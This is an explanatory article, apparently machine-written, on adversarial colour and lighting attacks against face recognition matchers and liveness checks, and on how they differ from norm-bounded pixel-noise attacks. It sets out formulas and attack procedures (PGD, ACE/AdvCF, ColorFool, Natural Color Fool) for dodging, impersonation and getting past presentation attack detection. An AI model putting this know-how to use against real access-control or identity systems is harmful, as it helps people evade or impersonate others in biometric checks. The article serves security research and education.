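# Colour and lighting attacks on face recognition, and how they differ from norm-bounded attacks

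## What does a face recognition system do with an image, and what can an attacker want from it?

Face recognition compares faces automatically to establish who a person is. Phones use it to unlock and to approve payments, licensing offices use it to catch people who apply for a second document under another name, and building operators use it in place of keys. Current systems use deep neural networks. *A comprehensive survey of deep face verification systems adversarial attacks and defense* (Kilany and Mahfouz, 2026) reports that these networks are above 99.8% accurate on Labeled Faces in the Wild, a standard research benchmark, up from about 97% for the early ones.

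That figure describes ordinary photographs. Attackers can also deliberately cause neural networks to make errors, and most research on this deals with faint noise spread over the pixels of an image. Another family of attacks changes only the colour of the picture or the light on the face. People may easily notice such a change, but it can still alter the system's output. Its effect depends on which part of the system it reaches. A system can use two quite different networks, a matcher that identifies whose face is in the image and a liveness check that tests whether a living person is present. A coloured light that makes no difference to the matcher may still cause an error in the liveness check.

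### From the camera to the decision

*Frankenstein in the Pipeline* (2026) gives the size of the data at each step for a system built on ArcFace, a widely used matcher. The camera records a scene of about 2 million pixel values. A detector finds the face and marks five landmarks on it. An alignment step uses these to rotate, scale and crop the face into a standard position, leaving a square of 112 by 112 pixels (12,544 in total). The matcher turns the square into an embedding of 512 numbers, and the system compares this with a stored embedding to produce one score. The colour of the original scene can therefore affect the score only through those 512 numbers.

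The early steps affect accuracy. Kilany and Mahfouz cite FaceNet, another well-known matcher, whose benchmark accuracy rose from 98.87% with a fixed central crop to 99.63% with added alignment. *Rethinking the Vulnerabilities of Face Recognition Systems* (2024) separates the enrolment phase, in which the system extracts and saves an embedding, from the later authentication phase, in which it extracts a new one and compares the two.

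A matcher on its own can accept a good photograph of an enrolled employee as the employee. Many systems therefore add a liveness check, which sorts inputs into live faces and presentation attacks such as prints, replayed videos and masks. Some liveness networks learn to estimate depth across the image, since a sheet of paper lacks the relief of a face. Systems may also compute a quality score, typically between 0 and 1, and reject images that fall below a minimum.

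Systems differ in which of these steps they include and in what order. *Rethinking the Threat and Accessibility of Adversarial Attacks against Face Recognition Systems* (Cao, Zhu and colleagues, 2024) describes a chain of liveness check, quality score and matching, in which a rejection at any point ends the attempt. *A Survey of Face Recognition* (2022) likewise places the liveness check before the embedding step in industrial systems. *Face Presentation Attack Detection* (2022) also describes a parallel arrangement, in which the liveness check and the matcher both process the face and the system combines their scores. In the serial arrangement, a presentation attack that fails the liveness check never reaches the matcher. With combined scores, a very good match might make up for a doubtful liveness score, depending on the rule for combining them.

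Other systems have no liveness check. The pipeline in Kilany and Mahfouz's survey runs from detection to matching without one, and a service that searches photographs on the internet has no person in front of it to check. A claim that an attack "defeats face recognition" can therefore mean that it fooled a matcher tested alone or that it got past a whole chain of components.

### Scores, thresholds and errors

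Most current matchers compare embeddings by cosine similarity, the cosine of the angle between two lists of numbers *a* and *b* when one treats them as arrows in space:

cos(*a*, *b*) = (*a* · *b*) / (‖*a*‖ ‖*b*‖)

The numerator multiplies the two lists entry by entry and adds the products. Dividing by the denominator removes the effect of the arrows' lengths. The result lies between −1 and 1, and equals 1 when the arrows point the same way. The system accepts the pair as one person if the score exceeds a threshold τ. Some systems instead use a distance, commonly 1 minus the cosine, and accept the pair if the distance is below a threshold. *CipherFace* (2025) describes a pipeline with this below-threshold test.

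A toy example with two numbers instead of 512 shows how a match fails. Suppose the stored embedding is (1, 0) and the employee's face on a normal morning gives (4, 3). The cosine is 4/5, or 0.8. If a change to the image moves the embedding to (1, 10), the cosine falls to 1/√101, or about 0.10. *Investigating Adversarial Robustness against Preprocessing used in Blackbox Face Recognition* (Croft, Du and colleagues, 2025) uses a threshold of 0.15 in one illustration. At that threshold, the system accepts the first image and rejects the second, although both show the same person.

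If the employee first presents a badge, the door camera performs verification, comparing the face with one stored embedding to test the claimed identity. Without a badge, it performs identification, searching all stored embeddings for the face. This search is practical because comparing embeddings is fast. For one matcher with embeddings of 4,096 numbers, *CipherFace* reports that detecting, aligning and embedding a face takes 1.21 seconds, while comparisons run at more than 800 per second.

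The system can make two kinds of error in either task. The false accept rate is the share of pairs from different people that the system takes for one person. The false reject rate is the share of pairs from the same person that it takes for two. Raising the threshold lowers the first and raises the second, so neither rate is very informative without the other. For verification against a claimed identity, the US National Institute of Standards and Technology's *Digital Identity Guidelines* (2025) limit both rates, to at most 1 false match in 10,000 and 1 false non-match in 100.

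Identification carries a higher risk of a false match because the system compares the image with every stored face. At a rate of 1 false match in 10,000 comparisons, a search through 10,000 strangers would produce at least one false match about 63% of the time if the comparisons were independent. NIST therefore states a separate limit for searches, 1 false positive per 1,000 searches.

To measure accuracy without relying on one threshold, researchers often vary τ over its whole range and plot the share of genuine pairs the system accepts against the share of different-person pairs it accepts. This plot is the receiver operating characteristic (ROC) curve, and the area under it (AUC) summarises it in one number. The AUC equals the probability that a randomly chosen genuine pair scores higher than a randomly chosen pair of different people. A perfect matcher has an AUC of 1, and random guessing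 gives 0.5. The AUC can miss failures caused by changes in colour or lighting. If a change of light lowered every score by the same amount, the ranking of pairs and hence the AUC would stay the same, but a deployed system with a fixed threshold would start to reject genuine users.

The liveness check can also fail in two ways, by passing a presentation attack or by rejecting a live person. The matcher's false accept rate, which testers usually measure on pairs of different people who aren't trying to deceive the system, includes neither error. A system with a very low false accept rate can therefore still accept a photograph as a live person.

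### What an attacker can want

NIST (2025), in its taxonomy of attacks on machine learning, defines an adversarial example as a modified input that resembles the original but changes the model's prediction to one of the attacker's choosing. Kilany and Mahfouz write the condition as f(x) = y and f(x_adv) ≠ y, meaning that the model f classifies the original image x correctly and the altered image x_adv wrongly. They add that people should be unable to see the alteration, and much of the literature enforces this with a fixed limit ε on the size of the pixel changes. NIST requires only that the two images be similar, and treats distance as one way to measure similarity. A strongly tinted photograph of a face can be an adversarial example in this wider sense, as long as the face is still recognisable.

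Whether a matcher answers wrongly depends on a second image, the one that produced the stored embedding. In dodging, also called obfuscation, the attacker needs the similarity between the altered image and their own stored embedding to fall below τ, as in the toy example. A person applying for a second passport under a false name would want this, but so might someone who just wants privacy. *AuraMask* (2026) describes filters that people can apply to their own photographs before posting them, so that a face search fails to link them to other photographs of the same person.

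For impersonation, the similarity between the embedding of the attacker's image and a particular victim's stored embedding must instead rise above τ. This is usually harder than dodging, because a dodging attack succeeds if the embedding ends up anywhere far enough from one point, while impersonation must bring it close to the victim's embedding.

The third goal is to have the system accept a presentation attack, such as a printed portrait of the victim held up to the camera. Cao and colleagues count an attempt as successful only if the liveness check classifies the print as a live face, the quality score stays above its minimum and the matcher assigns the image to the person in the portrait. The matcher doesn't have to make a mistake, because the portrait really does show the victim. It only has to recognise the victim under whatever colour or light misleads the liveness check, so a matcher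 that tolerates unusual lighting, which is normally desirable, helps the attacker.

As with impersonation, an attacker who achieves this goal gets in under another person's name. But the error occurs in a different component, and fixing one component may not help the other. Many papers use "anti-spoofing", "liveness" and "presentation attack detection" interchangeably, while NIST's identity guidelines treat liveness detection as one part of presentation attack detection. The guidelines define a presentation attack as any presentation to the capture device that aims to interfere with the system. Read literally, that would include a live person standing under a lamp chosen to interfere with recognition, even though a liveness check should accept anyone who is live.

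### What an attacker knows and can touch

In a white-box attack, the attacker knows the whole model, including its architecture and parameters. The attacker can therefore compute gradients, which show how a small change to each pixel or colour-filter setting would affect the score, and use them to adjust the image or filter step by step. Few outsiders know a commercial system this well. In its taxonomy, NIST justifies studying white-box attacks as a way to test systems against the worst case.

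A black-box attacker has little or no knowledge of the model but may be able to submit images and observe the response. If the system returns a confidence score, the attacker can see whether a small change helped. In the hard-label case, the system returns only its decision, for example by opening a door or keeping it shut, so the attacker can't tell when a change has moved the score closer to the threshold without crossing it.

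Attackers can also work without querying the target. They use a model they own to create an altered image and rely on transfer, the tendency of images that mislead one model to mislead others. Attackers often have partial knowledge of the target. Croft and colleagues study an attacker who has the exact matcher but does not know which face detector and resizing method the system applies first. The system may therefore crop the face differently from the crop the attack was tuned on.

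Attacks also differ in where the attacker can intervene. Someone who edits a digital file can set every pixel, but must then get the file into the system. A photograph posted online gets there when a search service collects it. A live check over the internet requires an injection attack, in which the attacker inserts forged media between the camera and the software that analyses it. According to NIST's identity guidelines, the forgery must still get past any liveness check. An attacker who instead changes the scene in front of the camera, with a lamp or a printed picture, needs no access to the file but has less control over the resulting image. The light reflects off skin or paper, mixes with other light, and passes through a camera that automatically corrects exposure and colour. A fine pattern of pixel noise may be lost in this process, while a broad shift in colour is more likely to survive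 because it doesn't depend on fine detail.

### Colour and brightness as numbers

A digital image stores each pixel as three numbers for red, green and blue (RGB), usually from 0 to 255. Equal values give a shade of grey. To make a greyscale version of an image, software replaces the three values with a weighted sum called luma. Cao and colleagues use the common weights:

luma = 0.3R + 0.59G + 0.11B

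The weights add up to 1, so greys keep their value. They differ because the human eye is far more sensitive to green than to blue. Very different colours can have the same luma. If a pixel's red value rises by 11 and its blue value falls by 30, the two changes cancel (0.3 × 11 = 0.11 × 30 = 3.3), and the greyscale version stays the same.

RGB mixes brightness and colour in all three numbers, while other colour spaces separate them. One common scheme describes a pixel by its hue (red, yellow, green and so on), saturation (how far it is from grey) and brightness. Multiplying R, G and B by the same factor changes only the brightness, as long as no value exceeds 255. Multiplying them by different factors, which is roughly what a coloured lamp or a tinted lens does, shifts hue, saturation and generally luma.

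A colour filter applies one rule to the whole image, so two pixels that start with the same colour end with the same colour wherever they are. Relighting can make those pixels differ. When a lamp moves to one side, the near cheek brightens and the far cheek falls into shadow, even if the skin on both had the same RGB values before. This changes the pattern of luma across the face, though the hue may hardly change.

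## What does a norm bound limit, and why do colour changes fall outside it?

Most research on adversarial examples limits how much an image's pixel values can change. A colour filter can change thousands of these values by large amounts while leaving the face easy to recognise. All but the mildest filters therefore exceed the limits.

### Three ways to measure a change

A norm turns a list of numbers into one number that stands for its size. Here the list is the difference between an altered image *x′* and the original *x*. For an aligned face of 112 by 112 pixels, with three colour values per pixel, the list has 37,632 entries. Laidlaw and Feizi (2019), in *Functional Adversarial Attacks*, describe what the three common norms restrict:

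- L0 counts the entries that differ from zero, which is the number of values the attacker has changed.
- L2 is the square root of the sum of the squared entries, the ordinary length of the change.
- L∞ is the largest entry, ignoring its sign.

If an image had only three values and an attacker changed them by 0, 3 and −4, the L0 norm would be 2, the L2 norm 5 and the L∞ norm 4. A norm-bounded attack must satisfy

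‖*x′* − *x*‖<sub>p</sub> ≤ ε

where p is 0, 2 or ∞ and ε is the budget. The images that satisfy this condition form a "ball" around the original. *Sibling-Attack* (2023), a method for impersonation, allows all three norms in its formula and uses L∞ in its experiments.

The choice of norm affects how the attacker can distribute changes across the image. Under L0, a few values may change drastically. Under L2, a large change at one pixel reduces how much the others can change. Under L∞, every value can change by up to ε in either direction, regardless of changes elsewhere. A common choice of ε is 8 levels on the scale from 0 to 255, usually written 8/255.

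### How the attack stays inside the ball

A white-box attacker searches the ball for the image that does the most damage to the matcher's score. Yang, Yang and colleagues (2020), in *RobFR*, a benchmark of attacks on face matchers, measure the damage by D, the squared distance between two embeddings. For embeddings of length 1, D equals 2 minus twice the cosine similarity, so D rises as the similarity falls. Their iterative dodging attack repeats one update:

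*x*<sub>t+1</sub> = clip( *x*<sub>t</sub> + α · sign(∇D(*x*<sub>t</sub>, *x*<sub>r</sub>)) )

Here *x*<sub>t</sub> is the image after t steps, *x*<sub>r</sub> is the reference photograph of the same person, and α is the step size. The sign of the gradient ∇D shows whether raising each pixel value would increase or reduce the distance. Each step therefore moves every value by α in the direction that increases the distance. The clip operation then moves any value outside the budget to the nearest permitted value. If a green value starts at 150 and the budget is 8, it must end between 142 and 158, so a step to 160 becomes 158. For impersonation, *x*<sub>r</sub> shows the victim, and the attacker subtracts the sign term to reduce the distance.

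This is a version of projected gradient descent (PGD), where "projection" means moving back to the nearest allowed point. Under L2, the projection shortens the whole change instead of trimming its entries one by one. PGD often starts from a random point in the ball. *Adversarial Robustness of Vision in Open Foundation Models* (2025) still describes PGD as the standard benchmark attack for evaluating defences. The older fast gradient sign method takes a single step of size ε.

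Attackers could instead add the L∞ norm to the objective as a penalty, but *Towards Evaluating the Robustness of Neural Networks* (2016) found that this works badly. The penalty depends only on the largest entry in the perturbation, so the search can reduce that entry while increasing another that is almost as large, and it ends up alternating between the two.

PGD is very effective against face matchers. *AdvBiom* (Deb, Mistry and Parthe, 2023) gives an example against ArcFace with a match threshold of 0.36. A single gradient step reduces the cosine similarity between a photograph and its copy from 1 to 0.27, and PGD reduces it to 0.12, with more visible noise. A stored photograph taken on another day would have a lower similarity to begin with, so the attacker would need to reduce it less.

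Yang and colleagues tested 15 matchers and searched for the smallest budget that fooled each one. With the iterative L∞ attack, the median budget ranged across matchers from 1.06 to 1.78 levels for dodging and from 0.77 to 1.41 for impersonation. These attacks were white-box, meaning the attacker had full access to the matcher, and an ordinary image file would round such changes to whole levels. Even so, the common budget of 8 is several times what such an attacker needs.

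In these white-box tests, impersonation needed a smaller change than dodging on 14 of the 15 matchers, although it is usually the harder goal and Yang and colleagues conclude that it is harder. The thresholds may explain the smaller changes. ArcFace's threshold corresponds to a cosine of about 0.28, and the embeddings of two strangers typically have a cosine near 0, so the attacker has to raise the score only a little.

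### Why researchers chose this limit

Researchers wanted adversarial images that people couldn't tell from the originals, and they used a norm as a convenient substitute for human judgement. *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples* (2014) also gives a reason that doesn't depend on human vision. If every change is smaller than the precision of the input, a classifier should give the same output. For an image stored in whole levels, that argument covers only changes smaller than one level. A bound of 8 levels relies instead on the claim that people won't notice the change.

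A norm also makes the problem exact. Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, begin by defining a set S of allowed changes and then train a network to keep its worst error over S small:

min<sub>θ</sub> E[ max<sub>δ∈S</sub> L(θ, *x* + δ, *y*) ]

The attacker chooses the change δ from the allowed set S that makes the loss L as large as possible. The defender chooses the network's parameters θ to make that worst loss as small as possible, averaged over images *x* with correct labels *y*. If the worst loss is small for an image, no change in S can fool the network on it. Without a defined S, a defender could claim only to have resisted the attacks tried so far. Some defences also provide certificates, which are proofs that no change in S alters the network's answer for a given image.

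Finding the worst case is difficult because the loss has many peaks. Mądry and colleagues restarted PGD from 100,000 random points around each of several test images and reached peaks of very similar height. They took this as evidence that PGD is close to the best an attacker can do with gradients. Their result doesn't rule out a rare higher peak. *Stop Walking in Circles! Bailing Out Early in Projected Gradient Descent* (2025) also notes that an accurate estimate may need thousands of iterations.

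Mądry and colleagues chose the L∞ ball as one workable set of allowed perturbations and left fuller notions of visual similarity to future research. *Is current research on adversarial robustness addressing the right problem?* (2022) points out that slightly rotating or shifting an image can produce a change with a large norm that people hardly notice, while a change with a small norm can remove an edge that matters to a viewer. A small norm is therefore neither necessary nor sufficient for two images to look alike, as *Perception-in-the-Loop Adversarial Examples* (2019) also argues.

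The limit is also relevant to security only if an attacker has a reason to obey it. *Motivating the Rules of the Game for Adversarial Example Research* (2018) argues that anyone who studies a set of rules as a security problem should give at least one realistic case in which an attacker would face them. An attacker would have a reason to stay within a limit of 8 levels if a person were going to compare the altered photograph closely with the original, but nobody makes that comparison at an unattended door.

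### A colour filter measured against the budget

Suppose, for simplicity, that every pixel in a face image has the same skin colour, with red, green and blue values of (200, 150, 120). A filter multiplies every green value by 0.7 and leaves red and blue alone. Green falls from 150 to 105, a change of 45 levels at all 12,544 pixels.

The L∞ norm of this change is 45, more than five times the budget of 8. Researchers often compute the L2 norm on pixel values scaled to run from 0 to 1, so the change at each pixel becomes 45/255 and the L2 norm is (45/255) × √12,544, or about 19.8. Noise that changed all 37,632 values by the full 8 would have an L2 norm of only (8/255) × √37,632, or about 6.1.

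| Measure | Green filter | Noise with an L∞ budget of 8 |
|---|---|---|
| Values changed (L0) | 12,544 | up to 37,632 |
| Length of the change (L2, values from 0 to 1) | 19.8 | at most 6.1 |
| Largest change (L∞, in levels) | 45 | at most 8 |
| Numbers the attacker can set | 3 | 37,632 |

The filter may be the smaller change under L0, because it leaves two of the three channels unchanged, but it is far larger under L2 and L∞. In the last row, the filter has one factor per channel, although two of them stay at 1 in this example. The noise attacker can set every value separately.

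To fit the L∞ budget on this image, the filter could reduce green by just over 5% at most (a factor of about 0.947). On an image with some green values at 255, the limit would be about 3%. Very mild filters therefore fit the budget, but the filter with a factor of 0.7 doesn't.

A filter also can't produce much of the noise in the ball, so neither set of images contains the other. On the flat image, a noise attacker can raise the green value of one pixel to 158 and lower that of its neighbour to 142. A filter can't do this, because it changes pixels of the same colour in the same way, which leaves the image flat.

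Laidlaw and Feizi prove that combining the two kinds of change yields images that neither can produce alone. Their proof uses a greyscale image and a brightness factor, but the green values above illustrate it. If two pixels at 150 are both multiplied by 0.7 to get 105, and 8 is then added to one of them, the result is 113 and 105. Noise with a budget of 8 can't lower a value by 45, and no single factor takes 150 to both 113 and 105. The proof needs only one pixel bright enough for the factor to change it by more than the noise budget, which here means any pixel above about 27.

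### What the attacker gives up and gains

An attacker who can set only three factors, one each for red, green and blue, can't exploit most of the matcher's weak points. The green factor's effect on the embedding distance is the sum, over all pixels, of each pixel's green value times its gradient. Contributions from pixels with positive gradients cancel those from pixels with negative gradients. A noise attacker avoids this by changing each value in its own best direction, so that every contribution has the same sign. *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples* describes how many tiny changes to a linear model's input can add up to a large change in its output if the input has enough dimensions.

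To estimate this handicap roughly, suppose the gradients at the 12,544 green values all have the same size and random signs. Noise of 8 levels can match the sign of every gradient, so its combined effect is 12,544 × 8, or about 100,000 units. The filter shifts every value in the same direction, so most of the gradients cancel and leave a sum of about √12,544, or 112. Its shift of 45 levels therefore has an effect of 45 × 112, or about 5,000 units. That is about one-twentieth of the noise's effect, although the filter moves each value more than five times as far. Real gradients are likely to have similar signs within a region of the face, which would help the filter, and a straight-line estimate becomes unreliable for changes as large as 45 levels. Still, the cancellation explains why a colour attack generally needs large changes.

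In return, the attacker has far fewer values to search, which matters most in the hard-label case, where there is no gradient to follow. In *Efficient Decision-based Black-box Adversarial Attacks on Face Recognition*, Dong, Su and colleagues start from an image that already fools the matcher and try to bring it closer to the original photograph. They prove that the chance that a random step brings it closer shrinks at least as fast as 1/n², where n is the number of values being searched. They therefore bias the steps towards the original and search a smaller grid of 45 × 45 × 3 values, which they enlarge to full size.

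Even so, the attack needs many queries to make the change small. For dodging against ArcFace, the mean squared change was 0.0028 after 1,000 queries and 0.000016 after 100,000. With pixel values from 0 to 1, these are typical changes of about 13 levels and 1 level out of 255. An attacker who tries ten settings for each of three colour factors can test every combination in 1,000 queries, though none may work.

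Smooth changes are also harder to remove. Fazlija, Zühlke and colleagues note in *SCOOTER* (2025) that ordinary image processing can smooth away small-scale noise. Laidlaw and Feizi suggest that large uniform changes may suit physical attacks for a similar reason, but they test only digital images.

### What "unrestricted" means

Without any restriction, an attacker could trivially avoid recognition by replacing the image with a black rectangle or a photograph of someone else. An unrestricted attack drops the limit on pixel distance, but a person must still see the same content in the altered image.

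In *Unrestricted Adversarial Examples*, Brown, Carlini and colleagues (2018) proposed a contest based on this. Attackers may submit any image, made in any way, to a model that must answer "bird" or "bicycle" or abstain. An attack succeeds if the model confidently answers "bird" for an image that all the human judges agree is clearly a bicycle, or the reverse. The image may look strange and need not be based on an original.

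Fazlija and colleagues found later usage imprecise and proposed a formal definition. It starts from an image *x* that has one correct label and that the model *f* classifies correctly. A transformation that no norm limit on the pixels defines turns *x* into *x′*. The result is an unrestricted adversarial example if it meets three conditions:

1. Semantic preservation: the label that people most often give to *x′* is the one they most often give to *x*.
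2. Attack success: *f*(*x′*) differs from that label.
3. Δ-imperceptibility: |E[R(*x′*)] − E[R(*x*)]| ≤ Δ, where R is a person's rating of how modified an image looks and E is the average.

They set the tolerance Δ to 0.2 on their rating scale. Comparing average ratings allows for people suspecting some genuine photographs of being altered. An old, badly lit image only has to look about as natural as others from the same source.

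The third condition is much stricter than the contest's rules. A strong tint that leaves a face perfectly recognisable would satisfy Brown and colleagues but probably not Fazlija and colleagues, who report that all three colour attacks in their human study failed the test. In *Adversarial Image Color Transformations in Explicit Color Filter Space*, Zhao, Liu and Larson (2020) aim for something between the two. Their images may differ visibly from the originals, as long as they don't arouse suspicion when seen alone.

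Both definitions assume an object classifier. For a face matcher, the label has to be an identity, so people must still see the same person in *x′*. That is harder to check, because people may agree less about a stranger's face than about a bird or a bicycle.

### Putting the limit on the colour rule

Laidlaw and Feizi restrict both the size of the colour change and the rule that produces it. Their "functional" attacks apply a single function *f* to every part of the input. An additive attack turns the values (*x*₁, …, *x*ₙ) into (*x*₁ + δ₁, …, *x*ₙ + δₙ), with a separate δ for each, whereas a functional attack turns them into (*f*(*x*₁), …, *f*(*x*ₙ)). Their image version, ReColorAdv, treats each pixel's colour as a point in three-dimensional colour space, and *f* moves that point.

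ReColorAdv defines *f* on a regular grid of colours and, for any colour in between, blends the values at the eight surrounding grid points. A hard limit keeps *f* from moving any colour by more than a set amount along each axis (in RGB, 0.1 on a scale from 0 to 1, or about 25 levels). A smoothness penalty discourages *f* from moving neighbouring colours in different directions. Without it, the light parts of a white car could turn green and the dark parts purple. PGD then adjusts the grid to mislead the classifier.

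Such an attack can have many parameters. ReColorAdv's RGB grid has 25 × 25 × 25 points with three numbers each, or 46,875 numbers, which is more than the number of values in a 112 by 112 face image. ReColorAdv is constrained because it must give pixels of the same colour the same new colour and change similar colours in similar ways.

Laidlaw and Feizi tested the attack on classifiers of everyday objects, not on face matchers. On CIFAR-10, a standard set of small photographs, the version that changed colours in CIELUV reduced an undefended network's accuracy from 92.2% to 3.0%. CIELUV is a colour space in which distances roughly match the differences people see. The RGB version reduced accuracy to 5.9%. Accuracy under attack was still only 4.1% when the images were converted to greyscale, presumably because the attack can also change luma.

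In their experiments, training against noise also gave good protection against a colour attack, even though that attack falls outside the ball. A network trained on noise with a budget of 8/255 kept 50.6% accuracy under ReColorAdv and 30.6% under the noise attack. A network trained on ReColorAdv kept 45.8% accuracy under ReColorAdv but only 5.7% under noise, so protection hardly carried over from colour to noise.

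### Has the bound only moved?

Since ReColorAdv has its own ε, attacks like it could be described as norm-bounded, with the bound moved to another space. The RGB version is norm-bounded because it changes no pixel value by more than about 25 levels, so every image it produces lies in an L∞ ball of that radius. The worked example, with its change of 45, would exceed this limit too.

Other colour attacks have similar bounds. Zhao and colleagues put an L∞ limit on their filter's settings. *Natural Color Fool* (Yuan, Zhang and colleagues, 2022) recolours an image with a 3 × 3 matrix and lets each entry move by at most 0.2 during the final adjustment. That limit is measured from a recolouring the attack has already chosen from a library of realistic colours, so the result can still be very far from the original image. Relighting attacks can also bound the coefficients that describe the light.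 Fazlija and colleagues explicitly accept attacks with a norm limit in some other space, as long as the pixels remain unconstrained.

The objection to the word "unrestricted" is fair, but the two kinds of attack are still not equivalent. A filter whose factors must stay between 0.7 and 1.3 can change a green value of 150 by up to 45 levels, but a value of 20 by only 6. Its largest change is about 77 levels, so an L∞ ball of that radius would contain every image the filter can produce. The ball would also contain noise strong enough to make a face unrecognisable, which is why, according to Laidlaw and Feizi, additive attacks need a small ε. A bound on the filter can allow large changes without allowing that noise, because the filter changes all pixels of the same colour in the same way.

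A bound on filter settings also lets researchers vary the strength of an attack and measure how the model responds. Zhao and colleagues cite this as an advantage of their own method. They criticise ReColorAdv for setting its parameters on a colour grid but limiting them by pixel changes and smoothness. Yuan and colleagues argue that ReColorAdv's limit is too tight and makes the attack transfer less well to other models.

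Researchers have also tried setting the bound in a space meant to match human vision. *Perceptual Adversarial Robustness* (2020) limits LPIPS, a distance between a neural network's internal responses to two images, with weights fitted to people's judgements of similarity. But LPIPS relies on a neural network, and *Attacking Perceptual Similarity Metrics* (2023) found that imperceptible changes to an image can often change which of two images such a metric ranks as closer to a third. Human ratings avoid this problem, but an attacker can't compute a gradient from them or use them to project an image back into the set people would accept. In practice, attackers search within a bound they can compute, and people can judge only afterwards whether the result still looks like an acceptable picture of the same face.

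## How are adversarial colour filters built, and do people notice them?

Researchers published several colour attacks between 2018 and 2022, and most of the newer ones gave the attacker more control over which colours change and by how much. The first attack shifted every pixel by the same random amount. Later attacks changed parts of the picture separately, used gradients or took colours from real photographs. The researchers tested these attacks on classifiers, networks that sort photographs into categories such as "lizard" or "kitchen", not on face matchers.

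### Random shifts

Hosseini and Poovendran introduced Semantic Adversarial Examples (SAE) in 2018. The attack describes each pixel by its hue H, its saturation S and its value V, which is the largest of the red, green and blue numbers. It draws two random numbers and adds one to every hue and the other to every saturation:

(H, S, V) → (H + δ<sub>H</sub>, S + δ<sub>S</sub>, V)

The attack then converts the image back to RGB and submits it to the classifier. If the label hasn't changed, the attack draws two new numbers and tries again, stopping after 1,000 attempts. The attacker needs only the predicted label, so SAE works in the hard-label case.

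Leaving V unchanged is meant to preserve the shapes of objects, but it doesn't keep luma constant. For example, a skin-coloured pixel with values (200, 150, 120) has a luma of about 162. Moving its hue a third of the way round the colour circle gives (120, 200, 150). V is still 200, but luma rises to about 170 and the skin turns green. SAE's hue shifts don't depend on what the image shows, so SAE is as likely to turn skin green as it is to turn a wall green.

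Shamsabadi, Sanchez-Matilla and Cavallaro (2020) designed *ColorFool* to avoid such results. A segmentation network first divides the photograph into regions and labels each one as a person, sky, wall and so on. The attack then works in Lab, a colour space in which L is lightness, *a* runs from green to red and *b* from blue to yellow. It leaves L unchanged and adds a random shift to *a* and *b* in each region.

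ColorFool limits each region's colour shift according to its label. Vegetation must stay on the green side of *a* and the yellow side of *b*, while sky and water must stay on the green side of *a* and the blue side of *b*. Regions that show a person keep their original colour, and everything else, such as walls and curtains, can take any colour. On attempt *n* out of at most *N*, the attack multiplies the shifts by *n*/*N*, so it tries mild changes first. ColorFool amounts to a separate colour filter for each region, so two pixels that start the same colour can end up different if they lie in different regions.

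These restrictions reduce the attack's success rate only slightly. Shamsabadi and colleagues report a success rate of 91.7% against ResNet-50, a widely used classifier, on photographs from ImageNet, a large collection of labelled object images. A version without the restrictions reached 94.8%. Most of these photographs presumably had enough unrestricted area for the attack to work, which a tightly cropped face lacks.

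### Recolouring with a network

The cAdv attack (Bhattad and colleagues, 2020) recolours images using a network already trained to add colour to greyscale photographs. The network receives the lightness of the original image and a few "hints", which are points marked with a colour, and fills in the remaining colours. According to Zhao and colleagues, the attacker uses gradients to adjust the hints and their locations until the recoloured image misleads the classifier.

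To keep the result plausible, cAdv gives the colourisation network hints from the parts of the image where its colour predictions are most certain, so those parts tend to keep their original colours. No simple rule describes the whole change, and the colours are sometimes patchy. The network also accepts only images of 224 by 224 pixels.

### Colour curves

Photo-editing programs let users adjust an image by bending a curve that maps old brightness values to new ones. Zhao, Liu and Larson (2020), in *Adversarial Color Enhancement* (ACE), turned this tool into an attack. They scale pixel values to run from 0 to 1 and divide that range into *K* equal segments. If a value *x* falls in segment *k*, the filter replaces it with

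*F*(*x*) = θ<sub>1</sub> + … + θ<sub>k−1</sub> + (*Kx* − (*k* − 1)) · θ<sub>k</sub>

Each θ is how much the curve rises across one segment. The θ values are non-negative and sum to 1, so the curve goes from 0 to 1 without falling. If every θ equals 1/*K*, the curve is a straight line and the image stays the same.

Suppose a curve for the green channel has four segments, with θ = (0.1, 0.2, 0.3, 0.4). At the segment boundaries it takes these values:

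| Input | 0 | 0.25 | 0.5 | 0.75 | 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Output | 0 | 0.1 | 0.3 | 0.6 | 1 |

A green value of 153 is 0.6 on this scale, which lies in the segment from 0.5 to 0.75. The two segments below it contribute 0.1 + 0.2 = 0.3. The bracket in the formula is 4 × 0.6 − 2 = 0.4, so the value is 40% of the way through its segment and adds 40% of that segment's 0.3, which is 0.12. The output is 0.3 + 0.12 = 0.42, or a green value of about 107.

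The filter applies a separate curve to each of the red, green and blue channels. With 64 segments per curve, the attacker has 192 numbers to set, compared with 37,632 pixel values in an aligned face. Because the curves never fall, a pixel with more green than its neighbour can't end up with less, which helps to preserve shading.

ACE is a white-box attack that uses gradients to find the θs that minimise

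*f*(*F*<sub>θ</sub>(*x*)) + λ Σ (θ<sub>i</sub> − 1/*K*)²

Here *f* is the classifier's score for the correct label minus its highest score for any other label. When *f* falls below zero, the classifier answers wrongly. The sum penalises curves that deviate from the straight line, and λ sets the weight of this penalty. An attacker trying to dodge a face matcher could replace *f* with the cosine similarity.

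AdvCF, a later version of the attack by Zhao and colleagues, replaces the penalty with a limit that keeps each θ between 1/*K* and ε/*K*. The filter then divides each θ by the sum of them all so that they add up to 1 again. The steepest segment can therefore be at most ε times as steep as the flattest. The example curve reaches that limit for ε = 4, since 0.4 is four times 0.1.

The main experiments use 64 segments and ε = 16. By the formula, such a curve can change a colour value by as much as 0.6, or about 150 levels, although the attack won't always need that much. The usual limit for noise is 8 levels.

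A colour filter lowers accuracy far more when its parameters are optimised to mislead the classifier. Zhao and colleagues applied two popular Instagram styles to their test images, and accuracy fell from 95.1% to 86.2% with one and 87.8% with the other. When they optimised the AdvCF curves to mislead the classifier while staying close to the same two styles, accuracy fell to 8.7% and 8.5%.

The Adversarial Lightness Attack (ALA) also optimises a filter but applies it only to lightness. Hues barely change, so the altered picture looks under- or overexposed instead of tinted.

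### Colours from real photographs

Natural Color Fool (NCF), by Yuan and colleagues, allows large colour changes but takes its target colours from real photographs. Its library has 20 groups of colour distributions for each type of object or surface in a public collection of scene photographs.

The attack divides the image into regions and picks a random distribution from the library for each type of region. It mixes these in proportion to the area of each region, which gives one target distribution for the whole picture. The recolouring is then

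*x′* = T(*x* − μ) + μ<sub>H</sub>

where μ is the average colour of the original and μ<sub>H</sub> the average of the target. T is a 3 × 3 matrix chosen so that the colours of the new image vary, and vary together, as they do in the target. Although the regions help to determine the target, the same matrix recolours every pixel. The result only approximates the colours that the library suggests for each object, so a person's skin may still turn an unlikely colour.

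NCF tries 50 random targets on a model the attacker owns and keeps the one that most misleads that model. It then improves the matrix with 15 gradient steps. It repeats this procedure ten times and returns the most effective image.

### Random search, gradients and transfer

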